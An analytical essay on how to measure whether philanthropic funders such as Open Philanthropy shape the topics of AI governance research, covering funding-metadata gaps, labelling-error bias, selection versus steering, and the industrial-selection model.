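| Broad | 200 of 6,000 (3%) | 400 of 6,300 (6%) |
| Narrow | 200 of 500 (40%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |

The share of research about catastrophe can be anywhere from 3 to 50 per cent of the same body of work, depending on how broadly AI governance research is defined. The broad definition suits someone who wants to measure that share across the whole field. The narrow one is better for studying the priorities of people who already work on advanced AI.

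The choice also changes a funder's measured influence. Suppose one funder paid for all 200 reports on catastrophic risk, and nobody would have written them otherwise. Under the broad definition, the topic's share without the funder would have been 200 of 6,100, or about 3 per cent, so the funder raised it by 3 percentage points. Under the narrow definition, the share would have been 200 of 600, or 33 per cent, so the funder raised it by 17 points, although the number of extra reports is the same. A researcher who searched only Web of Science would find no influence, because none of those reports would be in the corpus.

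## Can a paper be traced to the funder that paid for it?

Comparing funded research with unfunded research requires knowing what each paper was about and who paid for it. The direct way to identify the funder is to read the paper's acknowledgements, or a database that has copied them. An indirect way is to find out where the authors work and check whether their employer received a grant.

A 2021 survey asked machine learning researchers about 13 governance problems, from fairness in hiring to competition between the US and China, and about working on lethal autonomous weapons. Its funding acknowledgement is unusually clear. It names the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US defence programme, and gives the title of Open Philanthropy's grant, "Oxford University – Research on the Global Politics of AI".

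Even so, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit among the three funders. If each gets credit for the whole paper, the funders' totals will add up to more than the number of papers. Giving each a third avoids this but assumes that they contributed equally, and the acknowledgement doesn't list amounts. It also doesn't link any funder to any question, though the defence programme may have mostly paid for the questions about weapons.

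Giving each of the survey's three funders a third of the credit is reasonable for describing who paid for a body of research, but less useful for measuring influence. If the survey needed all three grants, losing any one would have stopped it, but if two would have been enough, losing one might have changed nothing.

### Reading the acknowledgements

Information about a funder usually passes through several hands:

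1. The authors name their funders in the paper or on the journal's submission form.
2. The publisher may send the names to Crossref, a non-profit that registers publications. Crossref sometimes adds a missing identifier for a funder by inferring it from the name.
3. Databases such as OpenAlex and Web of Science add funders by extracting them from the text of papers.
4. Someone matches the many spellings of each funder's name to a single organisation.

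Funding information can be lost at every step. *Funding Covid-19 research* (2022) reports that about a quarter of Crossref's records had funding data in 2019. *The Availability and completeness of funder metadata in Crossref* (de Jonge and Kramer, 2022) reports the same share, 25 per cent, for articles published in 2021. These figures are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the papers without funding data had a funder.

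The same two researchers avoided this problem by starting with 5,004 publications that they knew the Dutch Research Council had funded. Their update, *Funding metadata in OpenAlex* (Kramer and de Jonge, 2026), reports that Crossref had some funding information for 67 per cent of them, the council's name for 53 per cent, and the correct identifier for only 45 per cent.

*Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) checked Web of Science against the full text of 250 papers, and OpenAlex and Dimensions (a commercial database) against the full text of 100 papers each. The table combines the two sets of results.

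| Database | Dutch papers with any funder recorded | Share of actual funders found | Share of recorded funders that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 67% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAlex | 78% | 64% | 95% |
| Scopus | 78% | not tested | not tested |
| Dimensions | 81% | 60% | 86% |
| Web of Science | 83% | 73% | 96% |

A funder listed in one of these databases is usually correct, but a funder's absence is weak evidence that it didn't pay for the paper. Web of Science had the complete list of funders for only 54 per cent of the papers. For a paper with three funders, such as the machine learning survey, it could easily record only two, and anyone splitting the credit equally would then give each of them half instead of a third.

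The middle column is probably too optimistic for OpenAlex and Dimensions, because Dalsgaard and colleagues tested them only on papers that already had at least one recorded funder. However, their copy of OpenAlex dates from September 2025, the month OpenAlex began a project to improve its funding data. Much of the improvement since then comes from reading the full text of articles, which by February 2026 OpenAlex had not done for any of the closed-access articles in the Dutch sample.

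Matching names is hardest for small funders. Dalsgaard and colleagues started with 7.4 million different funder names from Web of Science. They grouped nearly identical names and matched each group to a register of organisations, first by exact name, then by alternative names, partial names and acronyms. They matched almost every name that appeared at least 1,000 times, but failed to match 74 per cent of the rarest ones. Many of the philanthropies that pay for AI governance research are probably closer to the rarest names than to the most common ones, which include national research councils.

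If a funder's name could refer to several organisations, it was matched to one in the same country as one of the paper's authors, and otherwise to the one that appears most often in OpenAlex. This is sensible for science as a whole, but a small foundation's papers could be attributed to a larger one with a similar name.

Open Philanthropy is also hard to search for because its grants may be credited under different names. The machine learning survey calls it the "Open Philanthropy Project", newer papers may name Coefficient Giving, and others may name Good Ventures. Papers that name the Silicon Valley Community Foundation need checking by hand, because it pays grants for other donors too.

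Changes in what databases record can also look like changes in funding. Web of Science began recording funders in 2008, mainly for the natural sciences. *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016) found that the database added funding texts for social science journals only in 2015 and still didn't cover the arts and humanities. *Funding information in Web of Science* (Liu, Tang and Hu, 2020) found that coverage of both had improved. Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, so a chart of acknowledgements of its funding in social science journals would have almost no usable data from before that year.

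### Matching employers to grantees

For the indirect route, a researcher takes the list of grantees from public grant records, finds each author's employer, and labels a paper as funded if that employer had a grant when the author did the work. Authors' affiliations are fairly easy to get. COMET (2026), for example, used a language model to extract them from every arXiv preprint up to December 2025 and matched them to a public register of research organisations.

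Matching papers to grants by date is difficult because a paper may appear a year or two after the research, when the grant has ended or the author has changed jobs. If a grant went through an intermediary, the person tracing the funding also has to reassign it to the organization where the research happened.

Universities are the biggest problem when matching papers to funders by the grantee's name. Open Philanthropy's grant for research on the global politics of AI went to Oxford University. Matching on "Oxford" would credit Open Philanthropy with the university's papers on malaria and medieval history. Even matching on a single department would include papers by people who received none of the money.

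Employer matching works much better for a think tank that gets most of its income from one funder, because that funder helps pay for nearly everything the think tank publishes. An analyst can then use the dependence ratio to split the credit for each report, so a funder that supplies 60 per cent of the think tank's income gets 0.6 of the credit.

It makes sense to trace university papers through their acknowledgements and think tank papers through their authors' employers. Papers with authors from both also need a rule. Counting a paper as funded if any author works for a grantee will exaggerate the funder's reach, while going by the first author alone will miss many collaborations.

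### How two studies measured company influence

Nobody seems to have traced AI governance papers to the philanthropies that funded them, but people have traced AI papers in general to company funders. The best example of doing this directly is *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025). It examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using funding data from Scopus, a database that gets this information mainly from acknowledgements.

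The study started with 78,333 funder names. One person looked up the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times and classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Software then searched the rarer names for variants of those companies' names. "Big Tech" in the study's title is therefore a loose label for corporate funders.

About 10 per cent of the papers from 2018 to 2022 had industry funding, 51 per cent had only other funding and 40 per cent had none on record. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only other funding and 10 for papers with none on record.

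Gnewuch and colleagues also make a misleading comparison of highly cited papers, because they use a different citation threshold for each funding group. They report that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding. Each threshold is the group's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. An industry-funded paper therefore needed at least 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with other funding needed 893. The percentages come from dividing these h-indices by the number of papers in each group, 4,801 and 25,190. This method tends to set a higher threshold for larger groups, so the medians are better evidence.

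The measure of insularity was the share of each group's citations that went to industry-funded papers. For industry-funded papers, that share was about 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups. The title calls this greater insularity, but papers with other funding and papers with no funding had an even stronger tendency to cite their own groups.

The results on subject matter bear more directly on whether funders influence research topics. The four most-cited fields were the same regardless of funding. The ten most-cited fields received 77 per cent of citations from industry-funded papers, 75 per cent from papers with other funding and 72 per cent from the rest. Gnewuch and colleagues see this convergence, along with the growing attention to industry-funded work, as a sign of Big Tech's influence. The same pattern would appear if researchers had become interested in the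 same topics for reasons unrelated to funding.

The researchers accept that citations can't fully explain why these patterns exist. They didn't study how much money companies gave, and acknowledgements often leave out help such as computing power, data and access to models. Their "unfunded" group also contains some funded papers, because authors forget to mention funders and because the researchers included papers whose funders they couldn't identify. A paper by a company's own staff could also be in that group if it has no acknowledgements.

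An earlier study, *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023), used employers instead of funders. It sorted 166,455 AI papers with affiliations in OpenAlex into academic, Big Tech and mixed. Almost 98 per cent were purely academic and about 0.5 per cent purely Big Tech.

They then traced how ideas spread, using phrases from abstracts as a stand-in for ideas. Suppose 200 papers cite a Big Tech paper whose abstract mentions "transfer learning", and 50 of those also mention it in their own abstracts. The phrase has a "sticking factor" of 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, for Big Tech. The same calculation for academic papers shows whether the phrase spreads better from one group than the other.

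Across all phrases, the sticking factors of academia and Big Tech did not differ significantly. When both groups used a phrase, it spread better from Big Tech. Giziński and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say Big Tech dominates. But a sticking factor can't distinguish persuasion from shared interests, since people who cite a paper on transfer learning are often already working on transfer learning.

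The two studies measure different things, so a professor with a Google grant counts as industry-funded in the first and academic in the second. The second method, from Giziński and colleagues, would need changing before anyone used it to study philanthropic funding, because it groups non-profits with academia, according to an appendix. A report from a grant-funded think tank would therefore count as academic.

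### Why a think-tank report is harder to trace than a cancer paper

Funding data can be very good in laboratory science. Grassano, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, read the acknowledgements of 7,510 British cancer papers and found that Web of Science had captured about 93 per cent of the funding data. (PubMed, the main medical database, identified fewer than half of the papers that thanked a funder, so the choice of database matters even here.)

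A cancer laboratory typically has grants for particular projects, and the funders expect papers to cite their grant numbers. A think-tank researcher paid from general support has no such grant to cite. *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) warns that acknowledgements may largely omit money from the authors' own institutions, which at a think tank could be most of the funding.

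Grey literature may also have no acknowledgements at all. OpenAlex's *Who funded this dataset?* describes the same problem with research data. About 15 per cent of journal articles from 2025 have both a funder and a grant number in OpenAlex, but only 1 per cent of datasets published since 2015 do, because datasets have no acknowledgements section to read. On Zenodo, a popular repository, depositors fill in the funder field for about 8 per cent of datasets. The figure is 57 per cent in the US Department of Energy's repository, mostly because its laboratories' systems already record which programme paid. Think tanks could do the same for their reports, but short policy briefs and blog posts currently tend to lack funding information, as datasets do.

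Software can help find funding statements in longer reports. In a test on arXiv papers, one small language model, *funding extraction modernbert base spanhead*, detected 95 per cent of the funding statements, and 99 per cent of its detections were correct. That is good enough to search thousands of reports, but the model won't help with those that don't mention a funder.

### What labelling errors do to the answer

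Suppose half of a funder's papers are about catastrophic risk, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else's, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. A researcher labels each paper "funded" or "unfunded" and makes some mistakes. Suppose 95 per cent of the "funded" labels are right (the positive predictive value, or PPV) and 70 per cent of the "unfunded" labels are right (the negative predictive value, or NPV).

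The "funded" group is then 95 per cent funded papers and 5 per cent others, so catastrophic risk makes up 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 30 = 49 per cent of it. In the "unfunded" group the figure is 0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 30 = 36 per cent. The researcher sees a gap of 13 points instead of 20. In general, if the errors are unrelated to topic:

*observed gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)*

Here that is 20 × 0.65 = 13. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces the result to Aigner (1973) and points out that more data doesn't fix the bias. Labelling ten times as many papers in the same way would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as biased.

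NPV also depends on how much of the field the funder pays for. Suppose a database finds 45 per cent of a funder's papers, as the correct identifiers in Crossref do, and never credits it with anyone else's. If the funder paid for one paper in twenty, a true gap of 20 points between its papers and the rest would appear as 19. If it paid for half of all papers, the gap would appear as 13. Missing records therefore shrink the measured gap most when one funder dominates the field, which is the situation the critics describe.

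The formula stops working when the errors are related to topic. Farahat gives an example in which a language model labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. The model almost never wrongly labelled a job as remote, so a check of the flagged jobs would have found few errors. But it missed 55 per cent of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8 per cent more than comparable ones it caught. As a result, the estimated pay premium for remote work was about 9 per cent instead of 15.

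Something similar could easily happen with funders. Suppose a researcher labels 200 of 1,000 papers "funded" and the other 800 "unfunded", and that 190 of the "funded" labels and 560 of the "unfunded" labels are correct. The funder therefore paid for 430 papers, 240 of which are wrongly labelled "unfunded". Suppose also that 30 per cent of the papers it didn't pay for are about catastrophic risk.

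| Catastrophic risk's share of the funded papers the labels catch | Its share of the funded papers they miss | True gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 points | 13 points |
| 40% | 60% | 21 points | 0.5 points |
| 60% | 40% | 19 points | 25.5 points |

We'd expect the second row if the missed papers were mostly think-tank reports on catastrophic risk. The funder's papers would then look almost the same as everyone else's. We'd expect the third row if authors tended to thank the funder only when writing about its favourite topic. PPV and NPV are the same in all three rows, so they aren't enough to tell which case applies.

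The remedy is to check a random sample from both the papers labelled "funded" and the others, using full texts, the organisations' accounts and, ideally, questions to the authors. Most of the errors are among the others, so checking only the smaller "funded" group would miss them. The checkers shouldn't know how the papers were classified by topic. In Farahat's study, a reader who could see the salaries seemed to judge jobs as remote partly according to pay, although that evidence is only suggestive.

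The sample also needs to be fairly large. If a researcher checks 100 "unfunded" papers and finds that 30 were funded, the estimate of NPV is 0.70, give or take about 0.09. Even if PPV is exactly 0.95 and the errors are unrelated to topic, the true gap behind an observed gap of 13 points could be anywhere from about 18 to 23 points. Testing whether the errors are related to topic would require comparing those 30 papers with the correctly labelled ones, and 30 is too few to detect anything but a large difference.

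## Do funders lead researchers or follow them?

Suppose somebody correctly labelled every paper in the field by topic and funder, and found that Open Philanthropy's grantees wrote mostly about catastrophic risk while other researchers mostly didn't. The result would look the same whether the money drew people to the topic or Open Philanthropy sought out and funded people who were already working on it.

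### How money and topics come to match

With steering, the offer of funding comes before the researcher's choice of topic. A law lecturer who writes about algorithmic discrimination might see a call for proposals on catastrophic risk and propose a paper on liability for AI disasters. Steering can also be shallow. She might instead add an introduction about catastrophe to a liability paper she had already planned. Anyone sorting papers by abstract would record a change of topic, although the research was nearly the same.

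In selection, a funder picks researchers who already work on a topic. The lecturer has written about AI disasters for years, and a grantmaker who has read her papers offers her money. Coefficient Giving's staff find most of their grantees themselves, so they have many chances to choose people this way.

Researchers also influence what funders want. In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the organisation increasingly needed researchers who could turn outside work on AI strategy into grantmaking plans. If grantmakers get their priorities from the field's papers, a new grant programme may follow researchers' interests even though it seems to precede most of the research on its topic.

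Influence can also go in both directions. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance lists "Secure, Governable Chips" as an example of research it might fund. That report came from the Center for a New American Security, which had received four of the 37 governance grants on Muehlhauser's 2020 list. So a funder can support a think tank, learn about a topic from it, and then offer money to others to study it, which would make it hard to tell whether the funder or the researchers led.

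Demand from governments, like the release of ChatGPT, can affect funders and researchers at the same time. Berger and Oehlsen write that since ChatGPT's release, governments, especially those of the US and China, have begun to prioritise AI competitiveness and access to semiconductors. A researcher might have taken up export controls in 2023 because officials wanted advice about them, and a funder might have paid for the work for the same reason.

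A shared background can have a similar effect. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that his "inside view" since 2010 has been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he is less sure once he takes other people's opinions into account. He held this view five years before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety. He also wrote that many of the people behind concrete progress on AI risk had been influenced by writings on the subject years earlier. If the same writings persuaded both grantmakers and researchers, they would have agreed about which topics mattered before any grants were made.

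ChatGPT's release affected everyone at once, so it mainly distorts comparisons between earlier and later years. Differences in researchers' backgrounds distort comparisons between funded and unfunded researchers, even within a single year.

### One survey, several histories

An invented example shows how little a survey of funded and unfunded researchers can tell us. It covers 100 people:

| | Work on topic A | Work on other topics |
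|---|---|---|
| Funded | 30 | 0 |
| Unfunded | 10 | 60 |

All of the funded researchers work on A, compared with 14 per cent of the unfunded ones. This gap of 86 percentage points looks like strong evidence of influence.

But suppose that 40 people already worked on A before the funder arrived, and the funder gave grants to 30 of them. Nobody changed topic, so A's share stayed at 40 per cent. If the 30 would have continued working on A without the grants, the funder had no influence.

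Now suppose that only 10 people worked on A before the funder offered grants for it, and 30 others switched to get the money. A's share rose from 10 to 40 per cent, so the funder's influence is 30 percentage points, but the survey would have the same numbers.

Most real cases are probably a mixture. If 25 people already worked on A, and the funder picked 15 of them along with 15 others who switched to A, its influence would be 15 points. Any figure from 0 to 30 fits the survey. The influence could exceed 30 points if some unfunded people took up A in the hope of a future grant.

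Knowing what researchers worked on before would help, but it wouldn't be enough to show whether the funder led them. Suppose 10 people worked on topic A before ChatGPT came out, 30 more switched to it because of ChatGPT, and the funder then gave grants to those 30. Their work histories would include 30 changes of topic, none caused by the grants. To distinguish this from steering, we would need to know whether the researchers switched before they had any reason to expect the money.

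The composition effect causes the opposite problem. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers already work on A, and 30 of those 40 get grants. Over the next few years, the funded teams double in size by hiring people to work on A, and half of the unfunded researchers leave the field. There are now 60 funded researchers, all on A, and 35 unfunded ones, 5 of them on A. A's share has risen from 40 per cent to 68 per cent (65 of 95), though nobody has switched topics.

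| What happened | A's share before | A's share after | Researchers who switched | Funder's influence | Gap between funded and unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 points | 86 points |
| Steering | 10% | 40% | 30 | 30 points | 86 points |
| ChatGPT, then selection | 10% | 40% | 30 | 0 points | 86 points |
| Selection, then composition effect | 40% | 68% | 0 | 28 points | 86 points |

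The gap between funded and unfunded researchers is the same in every row, so it can't measure how much influence the funder had. The number of people who switched isn't a reliable measure either.

About half of the 28 points in the last row comes from people staying or leaving, and the rest comes from hiring. If the funded teams had survived without hiring anyone, A's share would have been 35 of 65, or 54 per cent. These figures assume A's share would have stayed at 40 per cent without the funder. If universities would have hired the same newcomers to work on A anyway, the funder's influence would be smaller.

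### Holman and Bruner's model

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) formally models this kind of process to explain how a company's money could bias a whole scientific community without changing the mind of anyone who took it.

Holman and Bruner's example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Many doctors believed these drugs would prevent heart attacks, but a large trial reported in 1989 that they made patients more likely to die. Before then, some researchers had tested the drugs by recording whether patients survived, which took years. Others, such as Joel Morganroth, recorded whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. Those researchers published a great deal, became influential and made their method standard. Holman and Bruner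 stress that Morganroth had favoured the quicker method before he worked with industry.

Their model is a computer simulation of 20 researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. It works like this:

1. Patients do well 50 per cent of the time without the drug and 45 per cent of the time with it. The researchers don't know these figures. In each round, each researcher runs trials of whichever option she thinks is better.
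2. Each researcher has her own method of judging success, which may make either option look better or worse than it is.
3. After each round, the researchers update their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.
4. A company funds any researcher whose method exaggerates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount, such as 3 percentage points. The money lets her run more trials.
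5. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer who takes her place copies the method of somebody already in the field, and is more likely to copy a researcher who runs many trials.

The probability that a newcomer copies a particular researcher is:

*probability = trials that researcher runs ÷ trials all the remaining researchers run*

Suppose 19 researchers remain, each running 75 trials a round. Five of them have methods that favour the drug, so a newcomer has a 26 per cent chance of learning such a method. If the company now pays each of the five to run 100 extra trials, they run 875 of the 1,925 trials, and the chance rises to 45 per cent.

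Holman and Bruner found that in their model, the more money the company gave, the less often the research community settled on the better option. They assume that the researchers are honest and that none changes her method in return for money. The company still succeeds because researchers use different methods, those who produce more have more influence, and the company can choose whom to fund. If everyone uses the same method, the company has nobody to select, so its money has no effect.

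Holman and Bruner call this "industrial selection", a term that covers both the company's choice of researchers and the later change in the field. The chosen researchers produce more and train more of the newcomers, which changes the field largely by changing who is in it.

The model is about methods, but the same reasoning can apply to topics. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) argues that industrial selection is possible because scientists adopt different protocols, methods "and even research questions", often for their own reasons. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies, which can fund researchers with favourable views without interfering in their work.

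Bad motives aren't necessary either. A philanthropist who sincerely believes that catastrophic risk is the most important topic, and funds people who agree, could change the field in the same way. But the company in the model leads researchers away from a right answer, and there is no equally clear right answer to how much governance research should be about catastrophe. So the model gives us a reason to expect a funder to change the mix of topics, but not to think the new mix is worse.

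Asking grantees whether they would have chosen the same topic without the grant can miss much of a funder's influence. Even if they all truthfully said yes, the funder could still have changed the field a great deal by enabling them to stay in it, publish more or hire more people.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object to the model's assumption that the company knows from the start how much each researcher's method favours the drug, which no real funder could know. They suspected that this assumption produced the result, so they built a version with 100 scientists in which the company learns by trial and error. If a scientist it has funded produces a favourable result, the company becomes more likely to fund her again. Contrary to their expectations, the company could still disrupt the scientific consensus, and did so more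 easily when the scientists' methods varied more.

The objection matters even less for topics, because a grantmaker can usually tell what a governance researcher works on from her publications, whereas it is hard to predict what a scientist will find.

Both papers also model the arrival of a second funder. In Holman and Bruner's model, a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made things worse, because the company's money had helped make the researchers it favoured productive. The agency did much better if it ignored company-funded trials when judging applicants. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's version, a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the company's influence.

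Smaller AI safety funders won't necessarily provide an independent check on Open Philanthropy, the largest. If they judge applicants by their track records, they will tend to favour people whose track records Open Philanthropy's grants helped to build. Their spending would then partly reflect Open Philanthropy's choices, so we couldn't assume they would have spent the same way without it.

AI governance differs from the model in at least one important way. The simulated community always has 20 members, so its methods change slowly as individuals leave. AI governance has grown fast, so most of its members are fairly new, and the organisations that recruit and train them could change its topics much faster. The growth of MATS, a technical programme, gives an idea of the possible scale. Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, whose first cohort had five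 fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

These simulations show that a funder can have a lot of influence without steering anyone. We can't use them to estimate how much influence Open Philanthropy had, because Holman and Bruner chose the numbers for turnover, funding and training to illustrate the mechanism. Nobody appears to have estimated those numbers for AI governance.

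### Green-Lowe's two ratios

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, made one of the most detailed cases against the funders in a series of forum posts in 2025. He argued that they neglected advocacy in favour of research. Although this complaint isn't about research topics, it depends on the same kind of inference, that because the field resembles its funders, the funders caused the resemblance.

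He first counted the people working on AI governance in the United States, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He classified people mostly by job title, so a "fellow" or "policy analyst" was a researcher and a "government relations associate" was an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups.

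Some of his decisions about whom to include push the ratio up and others push it down:

| Who is counted | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus CAIP's 10 staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| The same, plus 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

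Each row adds one group to his original count. He left out CAIP because he expected that its staff would soon need other jobs. He left out the British researchers because he was counting only people who worked on US policy, though he thought much of their work was relevant to it.

How researchers spend their time matters more. A think-tank fellow in Washington may spend much of the week briefing officials. Green-Lowe estimates that the ratio would still be almost 3 if researchers spent 10 per cent of their time on advocacy and were half as effective per hour as professional advocates. If they spent a quarter of their time on advocacy and we counted those hours in full, the ratio would fall to 1.4.

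We can't check how he classified such people because he hasn't published the list. He says that many organisations in the field prefer to keep a low profile, and that publishing the list would distract from his argument. He offered to show it to people he trusted not to share it, and pointed out that anyone could make a similar list from public information in a few hours. It would be well worth somebody else doing so.

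His second count covers the people who choose AI safety grants at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one, for a total of 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 political experts. Using a similar method, he counted 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 academic-style researchers, or 3.8 for every political expert.

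This ratio is very close to 3.6, but it depends on how we weight the five borderline cases. If we count them entirely as political experts, it falls to 16.5 ÷ 7.5, or 2.2. If we count only the clear cases, it rises to 15. The number of people is small, some posts at Longview were still vacant, and he left out SFF's anonymous recommenders. The evidence supports his claim that few grantmakers had much political experience, but we can learn very little from the close match between the two ratios.

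Green-Lowe infers from the two ratios that grantmakers with research backgrounds prefer research because they find it familiar and easier to judge. He also writes that they have funded about three times as many research grants as advocacy grants, but he got that figure by counting people, not grants. Some of the researchers he counted may have university salaries or other donors, so the funders' own ratio could be quite different.

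Even if both ratios were right, they would be one observation about one field at one time. A better test would compare the five funders with each other, and Green-Lowe's posts contain some evidence for that comparison. He considers SFF above average in political expertise, and SFF funded CAIP and several other advocacy groups, which fits his explanation. But one of the LTFF's grant managers had worked at CAIP and left with a general feeling that political advocacy was unpromising. Green-Lowe classes the manager as having only a little political experience, but the case suggests that working in advocacy doesn't always make people more willing to fund it.

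### Other reasons for the shortage of advocates

Causation could also run the other way, since a funder that had already decided to support research would naturally hire people who could judge it. Muehlhauser's doubts about which policies would do good gave Open Philanthropy a reason to favour research, regardless of its staff's backgrounds.

Labour supply could explain both ratios. If most people who worried about advanced AI came from academic backgrounds, funders and grantees would both have ended up hiring researchers. Green-Lowe writes that effective altruism has very few senior political advocates. However, funders also affect the supply by paying for training, so a shortage of advocates in 2025 could partly result from which programmes they supported several years earlier. Open Philanthropy's examples of training it might pay for include GovAI's research fellowships and IAPS's policy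 fellowship. They also include the Horizon fellowship, which prepares people for public service, so its support isn't limited to academic careers.

US tax law also affects which groups get funded. The groups that lobby most freely are usually 501(c)(4) organisations. Donors can't deduct gifts to them from their taxable income, and many foundations can't give to them at all. When Open Philanthropy turned CAIP down in 2025, it told Green-Lowe that it had an "especially high bar" for such groups because sensitivities and tax treatment made money for them scarce. Another large foundation would have faced many of the same obstacles, so we shouldn't count their effect as Open Philanthropy's influence when we compare it with a donor of similar size and different tastes. But the obstacles can't fully explain the refusal, since Open Philanthropy did give $3 million to the advocacy group Americans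 for Responsible Innovation.

CAIP may also have been a weaker applicant than others. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and its record as a lobbyist. A former CAIP employee later conceded that it had hired too quickly, and that disagreements about its direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. Several funders turned it down, possibly because they all saw the same faults.

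Green-Lowe could fairly reply that researchers made those judgements, and that any bias towards research would affect how they judged an advocate's merits. A funder can't rebut a charge of biased judgement just by reporting what it judged. Green-Lowe also complains that the rejections contained no scores and little explanation, so an outsider can't tell a sound judgement from a biased one.

Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the argument. When he began the series, CAIP was 30 days from having to close for lack of money, and he was asking readers to donate. He was open about this and sent the posts about grantmakers to all five funders before publication so they could correct errors. His interest doesn't make his numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check his classifications carefully.

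CAIP's closure is better evidence of funder influence than either ratio. CAIP ran out of money and closed after several funders refused to support it. If we count its ten staff as advocates and assume they all left the field, the refusals raised the ratio of researchers to advocates from 3.1 to 3.6 without turning any advocate into a researcher. This is another example of the composition effect. Because several funders were involved, we can't attribute the change to Open Philanthropy alone.

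### The funder's account of its own role

Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen describe the organization as giving researchers a lot of freedom. They write that its flexible early grants went to many people who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies, and that they considered this "a feature of our approach, not a bug".

But a funder can select people for their interests and then leave them alone, as the company does in Holman and Bruner's model. We would expect a funder that relies on selection to give flexible grants.

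Disagreement among grantees is also weaker evidence of their independence than it seems, because a funder could accept any conclusion and still have a large influence on which questions researchers ask. The two papers on AI and biological weapons that Berger and Oehlsen cite suggest that Open Philanthropy didn't dictate its grantees' conclusions. But both papers were about the same topic, one of the catastrophic risks that Open Philanthropy cares about most.

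To show that Open Philanthropy didn't discourage criticism of AI companies, Muehlhauser posted examples of such criticism by its staff and grantees. A colleague had collected them as a convenience sample, and two of the journalists included turned out to work for a publication that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded. Even a better sample would be evidence about grantees' freedom to express opinions, not about how they chose their topics.

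In his 2026 letter, Berger warned against becoming a "strategic funder" that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". He contrasted this with Coefficient Giving's traditional approach of funding any opportunity that seems cost-effective enough. He likes that approach partly because it leaves room for grantees, who often know more about their own work.

But Berger gave the warning while explaining why Coefficient Giving planned to become more proactive. He wrote that many of its best grants had required staff to recruit a founder or, in effect, incubate an organisation, and that some teams would try to start more organisations that could grow quickly. A funder that recruits someone to found an organisation for a purpose the funder has chosen is leading. Berger also credits Coefficient Giving with having "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security.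 If that is true, it had a large influence on the field's size, even if it let most grantees choose their own projects.

Its calls for proposals are better evidence than its general statements, because researchers had to respond to them. Open Philanthropy's call on AI governance named six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as model evaluations and ways to govern computing power
- the development of government policy
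- policies for the leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis and threat modelling

Open Philanthropy would consider exceptional proposals outside these areas, but it excluded governance work that wasn't likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks. It also set a higher standard for general support than for particular projects. This pushed applicants to propose a project that fitted the call, whereas general support would have let them decide later what to study.

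The call gave researchers a reason to adapt their ideas as well as their topics. Open Philanthropy told applicants that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances. Its suggested readings included an essay by Ajeya Cotra, then an Open Philanthropy employee, arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover. But Open Philanthropy also said it expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from those of its staff.

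The six areas are so broad that a researcher already interested in catastrophic risk could probably fit almost any project into one of them. Someone studying liability wouldn't have had to switch to export controls, but someone studying discrimination in hiring would have had to change topic, or at least reframe the work. We therefore expect the call to influence how much governance research is about catastrophe more than which topics people choose within that research.

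Even here, we can't tell how many people actually switched topics. Most of the areas were already active research fields, and the call cited published papers as examples of what Open Philanthropy wanted. Perhaps nearly all the successful applicants had been working on those topics for years. The same uncertainty applies to Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research. Berger writes that a lack of funding and talent had by then become the main obstacle to progress, so some of the new grantees may have had their projects ready and needed only the money.

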